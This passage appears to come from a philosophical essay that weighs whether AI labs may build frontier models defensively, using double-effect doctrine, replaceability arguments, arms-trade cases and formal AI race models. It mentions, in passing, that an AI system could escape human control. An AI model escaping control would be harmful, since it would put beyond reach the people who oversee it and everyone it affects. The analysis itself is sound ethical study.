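All four conditions must hold at once. Gury was strict about means, and would not allow even a lie to save a man's life. He also held that, to be serious enough, a reason must be weightier the closer the act is to the harm, the more probable the harm is, and the less right the person has to do the act. Domingo had already said that it must also be weightier when there are fewer ways to prevent the harm once the act has begun. That matters a great deal for AI, since nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model, and a system that has escaped human control may be impossible to stop.

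### What the lab chooses and what it accepts

The act to judge is training a frontier model in order to study and shape it. Suppose, as seemed more plausible earlier, that this is not wrong in itself if the lab takes due care. The purpose also seems good, though no lab has only one. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a speech published by the Vatican (*Address by Christopher Olah*, 2026) that every frontier lab, including his own, is under pressure to stay commercially viable and at the research frontier, and is also subject to pride and ambition.

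Mixed motives do not by themselves violate Gury's condition about intention. McMahan (2009) argues in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* that defenders of double effect need only require that the agent's reason not be wrongful, not that it be the best reason for acting. Someone who refrains from stealing only because they fear prison does nothing impermissible. Wanting to earn money or make a famous discovery is equally acceptable, but it can distort a founder's judgement about which risks are necessary.

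Deciding which of the bad effects belong to the plan is harder. Finnis, Grisez and Boyle describe a man who spends his lunch money on something for the weekend, knowing that he will be hungry that afternoon. The hunger is certain, but it is a side effect because it was not part of what he chose to do. A practical test is whether the plan would have worked just as well without the bad effect.

Misuse passes this check, because a lab's research, sales and influence would not suffer if every criminal ignored its model. But the lab does intend to create the ability that criminals want, because skill at finding security holes is also valuable to the people who repair them. Uniacke, in *The Doctrine of Double Effect and the Ethics of Dual Use*, notes that several writers treat such dilemmas as cases of double effect. The comparison is sound as far as intention goes, but the danger is that people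 stop there. Williams-Jones (2026), in *When Intent Isn't Enough*, objects that asking what researchers were trying to do overlooks the harm that arises as others put their work to new purposes.

Theft is plainly a side effect too, but it weakens the argument for building more than most side effects do. A thief would copy the model's weights, the numbers a developer arrives at through training. If a lab builds a model to keep careless developers from leading, and one of them steals the weights, the lab has done that developer's work for it. A defender of building therefore has to count the chance of theft both as a harm and as a reduction in the good that building is meant to achieve.

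The AI lab wants a system powerful enough to be worth studying, but it does not want to lose control of it. Similarly, a laboratory that grows a virus to develop a vaccine needs the virus to be infectious but does not need it to escape.

Still, double effect may not be enough to excuse the risk of an escape. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a patient who would otherwise die, and a parent who throws a child out of a burning building. It argues that both intend to impose a risk, because they aim to replace a large risk with a smaller one. One could reply that the surgeon would gladly operate without any danger, so he accepts the risk without intending it. On either view, he is justified because the operation makes his patient safer overall. A lab that claims to be exposing the world to one danger to reduce another needs the same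 justification, and has to answer the objections about care and consent that come with it.

In Warren Quinn's version of the doctrine, which the encyclopedia also describes, harm is harder to justify when the agent deliberately involves the victims in something because their involvement is useful, even if the harm itself is not. Suppose a lab releases a model partly to find out how it behaves in the hands of millions of people. The lab doesn't want any of them to be harmed, but it has made them part of an experiment. Quinn would not forbid this outright, though he would require a greater benefit than if the lab had no use for their involvement.

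### The pressure on rivals

Market success is the hardest effect to classify. Anthropic calls commercial success central to its mission, but winning customers from competitors also gives them a reason to hurry. Anthropic therefore aims at something that makes its rivals speed up, so their hurry may not count as a side effect.

If the rivals did not speed up in response, the careful lab would have a longer lead and more time for safety work, so its plan would go better. A siege, as Walzer describes it in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), is different. The general who surrounds a city may lament the starving inhabitants, as the Roman commander Titus did outside Jerusalem, but he needs them to starve because he expects the sight of their deaths to make the city's leaders surrender. If everyone inside had enough to eat, the siege would fail.

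The lab's position is harder to defend than this contrast suggests, because taking a rival's customers and giving the rival a reason to hurry are nearly the same event. Philosophers call the difficulty of separating an intended means from a side effect this close to it the problem of closeness, and they have not solved it. Catholic moralists traditionally allow a surgeon to remove a pregnant woman's cancerous womb, though the foetus will die, but forbid an abortion to save a woman's life. Critics say the foetus's death is either a regretted side effect in both operations or a regretted part of the means in both.

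People's moral judgments also tend to shape how they describe an action. In experiments by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, people were more likely to say that someone brought about a result intentionally if they disapproved of the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who steers a runaway trolley into a workman. He seems to intend the workman's death if he does it to save a rare wildflower, but only to foresee it if he does it to save five people. After the same product launch, someone who dislikes AI companies will probably say that the companies want a race, while an admirer will say that the companies regret it.

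What a lab does is better evidence than either description. The pressure is part of a lab's plan if the lab brings a release forward to spoil a competitor's, or tells investors that the race is too close for them to hold back their money. Both plans would be less likely to succeed in a calmer industry. Getting companies to compete on safety, which Anthropic says is still its aim, is a harder case because it works only if rivals want to keep up with Anthropic, and Anthropic cannot choose whether they copy its safety policy, its release schedule or both. Here the lab intends rivals to want to keep up but only foresees that they will hurry, which probably satisfies the condition about means, though narrowly. But because the hurry is a close and very likely effect of what the lab does, allowing it requires a much weightier reason on Gury's scale than allowing misuse by an occasional criminal.

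Safety work can lead to a worse outcome. *AI Safety* (2024), a philosophical paper, compares it to chalk for a rock climber who is bound to fall. Without chalk she slips at four feet and gets up again, but chalk lets her climb higher, where the fall may kill her. If better safety techniques only let developers build stronger systems before the first serious failure, the world would be better off without those techniques. The argument assumes that the climber is certain to fall, and a defender can answer that good enough research might prevent the failure altogether. Gury's conditions do not forbid this kind of case, because they rule out using bad means to reach a good effect, and here the good effect leads to the bad one. But anyone who counts safety research as the benefit of building must also count as a harm the more dangerous systems that the research makes possible.

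### Paying to reduce the harm

The political theorist Michael Walzer thinks the traditional conditions are too easy to meet. His example comes from the memoirs of Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War. Richards was clearing cellars in a French village, and the safest method was to throw a bomb in first and look round afterwards. Because civilians might be sheltering there, he and a companion shouted down first. At one cellar they had shouted twice without an answer and were about to pull the pins when a young woman, who had been in the cellar with her family, came up the steps.

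Richards could have bombed every cellar without warning and still met the traditional conditions. Clearing out enemy soldiers was a legitimate act of war, the civilians' deaths would not have helped him, and over the whole campaign the good would probably have outweighed the harm. Yet Walzer thinks he had a duty to shout a warning, even though Germans in the cellar could have come out firing. Walzer therefore revises the condition about intention so that the agent must not only avoid aiming at the harm but also try to reduce it, "accepting costs to himself".

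The raid on Vemork shows how great the losses can be. In 1943 the British wanted to destroy a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water, which they believed German scientists needed for an atomic bomb. They sent commandos instead of bombers because a ground attack was less likely to hurt civilians. Thirty-four men died in the first attempt. The second succeeded without casualties. When the Germans resumed production, American planes bombed the plant and killed twenty-two Norwegian civilians.

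Walzer does not require soldiers to accept unlimited danger. Free French pilots who bombed factories in their own occupied country flew very low to improve their aim, but nobody expected them to replace every air raid with a commando attack. He sets the limit at roughly the point where any further risk would almost certainly doom the operation or cause losses too heavy for it to be repeated. He adds that if the likely civilian losses are still disproportionate after every precaution, the commander must call off the attack.

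For a lab, reducing the risk mostly means giving up money and its place in the race. It would have to keep a product off the market until it could guard against the worst misuse, even while a competitor sold something similar. It would also have to pay for security that brings in no customers and let outsiders look for faults it would prefer to find privately. Its leaders might object that a catastrophe would kill them too, but sharing a danger is different from giving something up to reduce it, and they stand to gain far more than most of the people they endanger.

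Anthropic has accepted at least one serious cost. According to a priest writing in the National Catholic Reporter, the company insisted to the Pentagon that nobody should use its technology for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused, and in early 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which in effect shut it out of federal contracts. Anthropic sued. This is good evidence that the company will give up money to prevent one kind of misuse, but weaker evidence that it would give up its lead, since it does not plan to slow frontier AI development alone.

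Walzer's limit does not seem to excuse this, even though a lab that falls out of the race can no longer carry out its plan. Walzer discusses the *Laconia*, a liner that a German submarine sank in 1942 with British families and Italian prisoners aboard. Admiral Doenitz ordered a rescue, but after Allied planes attacked the submarines, he told his commanders to save only the Italians. Walzer holds that rescuers may break off while they are under attack, but may not cancel the rescue in advance because another attack might come. By the same reasoning, a lab may drop a precaution that is actually making it lose its place, but should not rule the precaution out beforehand because a rival might benefit.

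### Grisez's single question

Grisez would judge the lab's leaders and the people who help them in the same way. In *Christian Moral Principles*, he describes double effect as a rather clumsy attempt to work out what people are responsible for when they accept side effects that they must not choose. In the book's discussion of cooperation, he argues that helping a wrongdoer needs no special principle, because when the help is not formal, the wrong is one more side effect that the helper accepts.

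The history supports him to some extent, since Mangan lists help with another's sin among the cases that moralists were already treating this way by 1600. On his view, a lab also does not have to decide whether a criminal's use of its model is a wrong that it helps with or a side effect of its own work, because it is responsible for accepting the danger in either case.

Grisez argues that an employee who receives exact instructions can carry them out for reasons of her own, but one with a broad mandate can hardly do the job without adopting her employer's aims. A research director who doubts that the lab should exist may therefore be more deeply involved in its plan than a technician who has never questioned it. Grisez also thinks Christians should refuse even material cooperation in a wrong that harms somebody else if their only reason to cooperate is their own good. He is stricter than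 the textbook writers who accepted an orderly's wages as reason enough, and his view would rule out taking a job at a dangerous lab simply for the salary.

### Whether intention makes an act permissible

Many philosophers think it is a mistake to distinguish harms by intention. McMahan, who defends doing so, recalls that when he was an editor of the journal *Ethics*, younger philosophers sometimes dismissed double effect in a footnote. The best-known objection comes from Judith Jarvis Thomson. In her example, a pilot asks whether he may bomb a military plant next to a children's hospital. Thomson thinks it would be absurd to tell him to look inward to find out whether he would be aiming at the plant or at the children. She thinks the answer depends on facts about the world, such as what the bombs would destroy and what the attack would achieve.

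T. M. Scanlon tries to explain why so many people believe that an agent's intention affects whether an act is permissible. In *Intention and Permissibility*, by Scanlon and Dancy, he separates two uses of a moral principle. We use it beforehand to decide what to do, and afterwards to judge how somebody made up their mind. Intention matters a great deal to the later judgement, and we mistake this for a reason why the act itself was wrong. Thomson gives the example of a dying patient in great pain who wants a drug that will relieve the pain but also kill him. If his doctor dislikes him and looks forward to his death, she has a serious moral fault, but the patient shouldn't have to wait for a kinder doctor. Uwe Steinhoff, whose criticisms Moschella sets out, sees no difference in permissibility between cases that differ only in the agent's intention.

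McMahan answers that nobody has to examine his own motives. A pilot who plans to bomb the plant because the explosion will kill the children already knows his reason, and we should tell him that he must not act on it. McMahan also argues that the objection would force us to give up too much else. He imagines a man whose enemy is about to murder him. You could save the man only by firing a gun whose recoil would break several of your bones, so you may decline. Yet it seems clear that you may not shoot him yourself, a moment before his enemy does, in order to save several other people with his organs, even though he would be no worse off. If so, what the agent does matters as well as what happens to the victim. The example is also a problem for any lab whose main defence is that the catastrophe was coming anyway.

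McMahan's argument seems stronger, but the dispute matters much less for a lab than for a bomber pilot. If Thomson and Scanlon are right, the conditions about intention and means don't determine whether building is permissible, but a lab would still have to take precautions and have a good enough reason. Walzer's requirement would survive almost unchanged, because anyone can see whether a soldier shouts a warning into a cellar. A regulator deciding whether to allow a training run could largely ignore the founders' motives. McMahan himself would let a commander send a skilled pilot with murderous intentions instead of a clumsy one with good intentions, since the commander is mainly responsible for the result. But the founders' intentions would still help the regulator predict what they will do when safety conflicts with keeping their lead.

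### Proportion when everybody could die

The other objection concerns the requirement of a proportionate reason. Critics in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy say that this condition is vague, and that more specific principles actually decide the cases it is applied to. With an ordinary medicine, benefits and harms can at least be measured. The Anscombe Bioethics Centre's *Principle of Double Effect* says that a company should not release a drug if studies show that it fails to help most patients and that serious side effects are common. Nobody can run such a trial for human extinction. It's also unclear what could count as a proportionate benefit. If the loss of all future human life is infinitely bad, the slightest chance of it outweighs every possible good. That would rule out building, but also standing aside if doing so carried some chance of the same disaster.

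Grisez denies that goods and harms can be measured on a single scale. He takes "proportionate" to mean that a person accepts the side effect without violating any other moral requirement, especially fairness. His example is a gardener who protects his crop with a poison that might also kill his neighbour's children. The gardener would object if someone else put his children at such risk, so he is probably being unfair, whatever the crop is worth.

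For a lab, the test is whether its leaders would accept the same risk from another company. Anthropic's founders did not accept it from OpenAI. They could consistently say that they would accept it from any company as careful as their own. But OpenAI's founders also believed they were the careful ones, and a rule that allowed anyone with this sincere belief to build would produce the race that Anthropic complains about. Under a fairer rule, someone other than the builder would decide who is careful enough.

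The proportionality condition is also easier to apply if both sides of the comparison concern the same harm. Benefits such as cures for disease and economic growth are then excluded, and the comparison is between the chance of catastrophe with the lab and the chance without it. This comparison makes sense even if extinction is infinitely bad or impossible to value. Its weakness is the evidence for those chances, because a lab that wants to build needs to be pessimistic about its rivals and optimistic about itself, and too much of either favours building.

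In a later preface to his book, Walzer faced a similar problem with the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He thought the calculation could favour war only if one was optimistic about the harm the war would do, and he argued that nobody is morally allowed such optimism about risks they impose on others. A lab that followed this rule would take the worst credible estimate of its own danger and a modest estimate of the good it expects to do, and build only if the argument still held. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe saw how easily people avoid such discipline. *The Use and Abuse of Double Effect*, in First Things, quotes her blaming Catholics' lack of concern about the killing of innocent people in war on "double-think about double-effect".

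Under Domingo's standard, an act needs the weightiest reason when nobody can prevent the harm once it has begun. Extinction is the extreme case, and the only reason that could be weighty enough to risk it is that extinction would be more likely if this lab did not build the system.

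## Testing whether someone worse would build it anyway

A lab that says someone worse would build the system anyway is comparing our world with one that nobody can observe, in which the lab never trained it. Philosophers have mostly examined such comparisons through people who make or sell weapons, who often use the same defence. The arms trade also offers some evidence about whether the defence is true.

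### A chemist and his keener rival

The best-known example comes from *A critique of utilitarianism* (1973), in which the philosopher Bernard Williams attacks the view that the right act is whichever has the best results. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find a job. His health is poor. His wife has to work, and the strain this puts on the family is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes chemical warfare. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on regardless, and the job will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and would probably push the research harder.

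A utilitarian would tell George to take the job, since his family would gain and the weapons would come more slowly. Williams doubts that this is right, because it makes George as responsible for what the other chemist would do as for what George does himself. He also thinks it threatens George's integrity, by which he means something closer to wholeness than to honesty. George has built his life partly around convictions like his opposition to these weapons, and the utilitarian asks him to drop that conviction because of somebody else's plans.

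Williams does not treat integrity as an absolute barrier. In his companion example, a traveller called Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free nineteen if Jim will shoot one. Williams allows that Jim might be right to accept, but denies that this is obvious. A lab's defender could say that the lab is more like Jim than George, because so many lives are at stake. But Jim knows what will happen if he refuses, and the captives are begging him to accept. A lab knows much less about what its rivals would do, and it has not asked most of the people it hopes to protect.

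George and the keener chemist are also competing for a single post, so if George takes it, the other man does not. But a new lab does not replace an existing one. OpenAI kept operating when Anthropic opened, so Anthropic's founders added another lab while any counterpart of the keener chemist could keep working at OpenAI. An engineer offered a job at an existing lab is closer to George's position, because if she turns it down, the lab will hire someone else.

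Williams dismisses the idea that George's choice might set an example that changes the result, because George is too obscure and other chemists have probably already made up their minds about such work. Neither reason applies to a company whose chief executive publishes essays on the race and whose rivals study every release.

### Glover on making no difference

Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) is partly a reply to Williams. Glover, an Oxford philosopher, thinks we should judge acts by their consequences, so he can't simply dismiss the excuse that someone else will do it. He starts with a scientist who joins a chemical weapons programme and with British arms sales to South Africa. He points out that if the excuse works in these cases, it would also excuse a hired killer or the overseer of a gas chamber, because somebody is always willing to do such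 work.

Glover rejects the popular answer of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. Following the philosopher David Lyons, he argues that the question has to describe the act fully. The right question is what would happen if every qualified scientist accepted weapons work whenever an equally qualified person would otherwise take it, and the answer is the same as for one scientist. Versions of the test that ignore what other people will really do can have terrible results. A country in a nuclear stand-off might reason that the world would be better if every country disarmed, then disarm alone and be destroyed. Glover's argument supports Karnofsky and Carlsmith, who respond similarly when critics tell careful labs to follow the rule they would want every lab to follow.

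Glover is much less sympathetic to the excuse that someone else would take the job when he considers side effects. If George refuses, he may find more useful work, while the other candidates probably aren't choosing their careers by what is useful to society. Colleagues who respect him will think better of weapons research if he joins it, and a refusal on principle may make it slightly less respectable. If he joined planning to work as slowly as he could without getting sacked, he would have to deceive his employers every day, and Glover doubts that people can confine such a habit to one part of their lives. The same concern applies to anyone who plans to slow an AI lab down from the inside.

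Glover admits that side effects won't always defeat the excuse. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be justified in taking the job. Glover suggests that Bertrand Russell would not have been, since many people would have noticed what he did. A well-known lab is more like Russell than like the obscure scientist.

Glover calls side effects that reinforce themselves "spirals". When people sell a currency, confidence in it falls, so more people sell. One more sale may have an effect out of proportion to its size, but nobody can say in advance at what point a run will start. A new competitor in a technological race may likewise prompt others to spend more, which prompts it to spend more.

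Glover does not count a person's contribution to a harm as zero just because nobody can detect it. He imagines a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a hundred beans. In the first raid, each bandit takes one villager's lunch. The bandits then have moral doubts, so in the next raid each takes one bean from every plate. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, but all the lunches are still gone. Glover holds each bandit responsible for a hundredth of the total, which is one lunch. He restricts the principle to harms that come in degrees, which excludes outcomes like winning or losing an election. Extinction is all or nothing, but the *chance* of extinction comes in degrees, so five labs that each raise it by an amount too small to measure are like the bandits.

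The Pomona College lecture notes *Making No Difference* (2021) question how Glover's paper deals with fairness. Glover thinks that someone who stops helping to push a car is unfair to the others, because they then have to push harder, but that someone who doesn't vote isn't unfair in this way, because other voters are not burdened. The notes reply that shirking may be unfair even if it burdens nobody. A lab that kept building while its rivals paused would be unfair on both views, since the rivals would lose customers by pausing.

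Glover mainly disagrees with Williams about what remains after we have counted all the side effects. He thinks that people who follow the principle in Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture, that the lie may come into the world, but not through me, may keep their hands clean at somebody else's expense. He compares them to the old woman in *The Brothers Karamazov* whom an angel is pulling out of a lake of fire with an onion. When other sinners grab hold, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks. Glover says we can admire a man who cannot bring himself to shoot one of the captives and still think that he should have done it.

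McMahan's case of the man shot for his organs just before his enemy would have killed him is a reason to side with Williams. But a lab can also fail by Glover's standard, because he excuses people only when they are right about what would happen without them. Another objection to Glover's view is that it would be disastrous if most people adopted it, since most people are biased towards themselves. He answers that intelligent people would allow for spirals, and that a true moral view might sometimes have to stay secret. Anthropic has published its version of the argument, and any company can repeat it.

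### When an exporter refuses to sell

The arms trade is a useful test because governments do sometimes refuse to sell. In 2015 King Abdullah of Jordan asked the United States for armed drones to patrol his borders against the Islamic State. Washington turned him down, and Jordan bought Chinese CH-4 drones that year, according to War on the Rocks' *How the Trump Administration Can Limit China's Arms Exports*. Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence institute, says in RUSI's *China Meets Growing Demand for Armed Drones in Middle East* (2019) that China filled a gap left by American refusals, with drones that were less capable but available to almost any country. The United Arab Emirates also bought Chinese drones after an American refusal. The refusals did not keep armed drones from these buyers, and Jack Watling, also of RUSI, says in its *Pentagon is scrambling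 as China 'sells the hell out of' armed drones* (2019) that the Trump administration then relaxed its own rules, partly because China was filling the gap.

Other cases give the exporter's excuse less support. *If we don't sell it, someone else will* (2023), a study by the Stimson Center in Washington, looks at Pakistan and Turkey. The United States cut off arms to Pakistan several times, mostly over its nuclear programme and military coups. Pakistan turned to China, which has supplied more than 40 per cent of Pakistan's imported weapons since the 1960s. But for decades China mainly sold it small arms and other simple equipment, and Pakistan has made concessions to Washington to keep its American F-16 fighters flying.

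During the American arms embargo of 1975 to 1978, Turkey bought mostly from other NATO countries, not from America's rivals, and those countries have often coordinated their own restrictions. Its bases, training and repair workshops were all set up for NATO equipment, which made switching expensive. The embargo also pushed Turkey to make its own weapons. It has since cut the imported share of its military equipment from 70 to 30 per cent and become a major arms exporter. The Stimson Center calls for large statistical studies, and two case studies plus some drone sales cannot show how often refusals fail. They do show that other sellers step in quickly when the product is easy to replace and someone is keen to sell it, and slowly when the buyer depends on the original supplier or other suppliers also hold back.

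A business that pays for one company's model can easily switch to a competitor's, so a lab that refuses a customer will often lose the sale to another lab. But only a few companies have the computing power and skills to train a model stronger than any in existence. The excuse that someone else would do it anyway is therefore better for selling what others already sell than for being the first to build something.

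The argument for arms sales that most resembles the one for building frontier AI defensively concerns Saudi Arabia's war in Yemen. British ministers said that selling weapons to the Saudis gave Britain influence, which it could use to make them fight more lawfully than other suppliers would. In *The Morality of Substitution Intervention*, Christensen points out that this argument depends on what would happen without British sales. Another supplier with just as much influence might replace Britain. Or nobody might, and the Saudis could fight on with no outsider to restrain them. Or the Saudis might be unable to fight as brutally without British weapons. Britain's argument is weak in the first scenario if the replacement would be equally humane, and weak in the last because the war would be less terrible. Christensen concludes that the sales are unjustified, because it isn't plausible that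 Britain has used its influence to do enough good to offset the harm.

If a careful lab had never existed, another careful lab might have taken its place, careless labs might have taken its customers and staff and gone on at the same speed, or the whole field might have moved more slowly without its money, talent and prestige. Defenders usually have the second outcome in mind. They need to show that it is the most likely of the three, and that the lab has used its influence to actually reduce danger, which Britain failed to do.

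Christensen, in *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes*, also distinguishes an exporter who sells only if the sale is unlikely to make a difference from one who would sell regardless. This suggests asking a lab's leaders whether they would stop if they learned that nobody else was going to build. If they would continue, they are not building because of their rivals. He adds that one country's sale can replace another's, but one country's invitation to an arms fair does not replace another's, because a tyrant can accept them all. He is concerned with the insult to the tyrant's victims, but the point about replacement also applies to a lab's appeals to investors and its announcements that much stronger AI is close. These add to the excitement that its rivals create and do not displace any of it.

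### How much of the race has to be coming anyway

The following numbers are made up, and the letters have different meanings from those in the earlier inequality. Suppose that building adds *a* = 5 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe through racing, because rivals hurry to keep up. The lab's safety work removes *s* = 2 points. The lab then seems to make the world more dangerous by 3 points. But its defenders say that much of the racing would have happened anyway. If *r* is the share that would have happened anyway, the lab has really added only *a*(1 − *r*), and building helps when

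*s* > *a*(1 − *r*), which means *r* > 1 − *s*/*a*.

With these figures the lab breaks even at *r* = 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. If 90 per cent of the racing would have happened anyway, the lab adds half a point of risk and removes two, for a net reduction of 1.5 points. If only half would have happened anyway, it adds 2.5 points and removes two, for a net increase of half a point. Reasonable people could easily disagree about whether *r* is 0.5 or 0.9, and therefore about whether the lab raises or lowers the risk.

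The threshold depends only on the ratio of *s* to *a*. *r* would need to exceed 0.2 if the safety work removed 4 points, and 0.9 if it removed half a point. A lab whose safety work outweighs all the racing it causes doesn't need the replaceability argument, though few defenders claim that much.

The formula leaves out the risk from the lab's own systems. Call this *c*, after subtracting the risk other companies' systems would have posed in their place. The condition becomes *r* > 1 − (*s* − *c*)/*a*. With *c* at 1 point, *r* has to exceed 0.8. Once *c* reaches 2 points, it cancels the gain from the lab's safety work, so no value of *r* is high enough and the lab can't defend building by saying that others would have raced anyway.

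Uncertainty about *r* does not necessarily count against building. Someone who thinks *r* is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5 should expect the lab to lower the risk by half a point on average. But under Walzer's rule against being optimistic about risks one imposes on others, the lab would use 0.5 and so not build.

The defence also makes two demands on rivals that are in tension. They must largely ignore how fast the careful lab moves for *r* to be high, but follow its safety measures closely for *s* to be high, or its research will protect only its own customers. Rivals could do both if the safety measures were cheap and useful, as Karnofsky hopes, and if the rivals were already moving as fast as they could. But a company that watches a competitor closely enough to copy its safety policy is likely to notice its products too.

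### Two labs that each answer the other

So far we have treated the rivals' behaviour as fixed, but they may be asking the same question about the careful lab. Suppose one of two labs makes these estimates of the risk of catastrophe, for illustration.

| | The other lab pauses | The other lab builds |
|---|---|---|
| **I pause** | 5% | 20% |
| **I build** | 15% | 18% |

This lab should build if the other lab is building, because 18 per cent is better than 20, but it should pause if the other lab has paused, because 5 per cent is much better than 15. This is not a prisoner's dilemma, because neither lab does better by building if the other pauses. Neither lab has a reason to change course alone if both are pausing at 5 per cent or if both are building at 18 per cent.

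Two labs that sincerely want to avoid a catastrophe can therefore end up with more than three times the necessary risk. Each could truthfully say that the other was building, but it would also be the reason the other was building.

The table shows how sure a lab has to be that its rival will build anyway before building is the safer choice. Let *p* be the probability that the other lab will build regardless of what this one does. The expected risk from building is 15 + 3*p*, and from pausing it is 5 + 15*p*. Building is safer only when *p* is greater than 5/6, or about 83 per cent. On these figures, thinking that a rival will *probably* go ahead isn't enough reason to build.

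More rivals make that level easier to reach. Suppose there are four, each decides independently, and one builder is enough to produce the risks in the right-hand column. If each has a 50 per cent chance of building, the probability that at least one will is about 94 per cent. If each has a 10 per cent chance, it is about 34 per cent. Founding a careful lab also gives everyone else one more competitor to worry about, which slightly strengthens their own argument for building.

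The table also relies on this lab's flattering belief that the risk is 15 per cent if it builds alone but 20 per cent if the other lab does. The other lab presumably believes the opposite, and they can't both be right. If the risk is really 18 per cent whichever of them builds alone, joining a rival that has already started gains nothing.

In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) notice the same circularity in a different setting. They imagine a company that makes a digital copy of a human mind, called Emma, and mistreats her while making her safe to use. The company says that if it slowed down to treat her well, less ethical rivals would get ahead and treat such minds even worse. Bradley and Saad call this rationale "perversely self-fulfilling", because companies that act on it create the competition they use to justify it, which they could weaken by ignoring it.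 They don't think this decisively refutes the rationale, since the ethics of technological races is difficult, but they hold that the leading company has a special duty not to add to such a race. Their reasoning about cruelty to artificial minds also applies to a race that endangers everyone.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can, is probably not even in the racer's own interest. They dispute supporters' claim that racing is the best choice whatever an opponent does, because they think it sacrifices some safety for speed, may bring smaller benefits than racers expect, and makes opponents more likely to race.

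Karnofsky's reply about developers who don't fear the danger in effect puts *p* close to 1 for them, and at that value the table favours building. That supports building in response to a known reckless rival, but gives much less support to building because one might appear.

### What race models predict

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents an early and influential formal model of such races. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a certain level of skill and chooses how much care to take on a scale from 0 to 1. A team's score is its skill minus its care, and the highest score wins. The winner's care is also the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster, so a winner that takes no care is certain to cause one.

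A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and one is ahead by *d*. If the leader takes care *x*, the other team can win only by taking less care than *x* − *d*, so winning is worth at most *x* − *d* to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*x*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The other team will therefore hold back as long as *x* is no greater than *d*/*e*. With a lead of 0.2 and total enmity, the leader's care is limited to 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.4, care rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50 per cent. Halving the lead would then halve the leader's care.

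Defenders of a careful lab can take some comfort from this, since a long lead gives the leader room to be careful. But a new lab that catches up with the leader shortens the lead. The argument for building defensively also depends on claiming that it would be terrible for a particular rival to win, and making that claim raises *e*.

Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, knowing how close rivals are can also increase it, because teams can then tell how much care they must give up to beat them. *AI race*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the model fits any technology in which teams can go faster by taking less care and the first to finish gets most of the benefit.

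The model leaves out safety research that one team does and all the others use, which is the main benefit that safety-focused labs claim, so it is more informative about *a* than about *s*. It also assumes that the race has a single finish line. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that the race may never end, and that companies that arrive late sometimes do better by learning from the leader's mistakes. Companies have little reason to skimp on safety if being first is worth little.

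Newer models disagree about whether fear of disaster slows anyone down. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it does not, because a catastrophe hurts every racer equally whoever causes it and so cancels out when each compares being first with being second. In a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms decide how fast to approach a safety threshold that rises over time. According to the summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the firms can go on racing forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high, and they find it harder to pace themselves when they can't see each other's capabilities. This and the earlier finding that information is dangerous can both be true, because knowing how strong a rival is can tempt a firm to race but can also let it check that the rival has slowed down.

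*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people played a game. Unsafe moves earned more immediately and advanced players faster, but made a setback more likely if they won or tied. Players took more risks when they were behind. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks, so the game does not show how people behave when they endanger everyone. Still, it suggests that a careful lab reduces its rivals' caution most by overtaking them.

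Askell and colleagues, who were all at OpenAI when they wrote, were more hopeful about cooperation. They thought companies would cooperate more easily if they trusted one another, gained a lot by cooperating, and lost a lot if everybody cheated. It would also help if a company lost little by cooperating alone and gained little by cheating alone. In the two-lab table, pausing alone raises the risk from 18 per cent to 20, so a modest improvement in what a paused lab could still do for safety would remove the reason to build. They also warned that treating companies as interested only in profit can make them behave that way.

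### What safety-focused labs have changed

The evidence most damaging to the labs comes from before Anthropic existed. In *Empire of AI* (2025), her history of OpenAI, Karen Hao reports that Dario Amodei was among the strongest supporters of building much larger language models there. He wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, when researchers thought a few dozen chips were a lot. Some colleagues preferred to scale up more gradually. Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible but delay releasing the result, because a long lead would give it time to be careful.

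This was defensive building on a smaller scale, and it went wrong partly because the people who built the lead did not decide how it was used. In January 2020 Amodei, three other future founders of Anthropic and several colleagues published their findings on how predictably models improve with size, data and computing power, which showed competitors that scaling would work. In June OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3. According to Hao, Amodei and his allies felt that Altman had let them believe they had a say in such decisions when he had already made them.

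Hao also disputes that others would have done the same soon afterwards. Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind GPT-3, but its leaders did not pool their efforts on giant models until ChatGPT alarmed them in late 2022. Chinese companies also began to spend heavily only after that. If she is right, the share of the race that would have happened anyway was low in 2020, perhaps well below the illustrative break-even point of 0.6.

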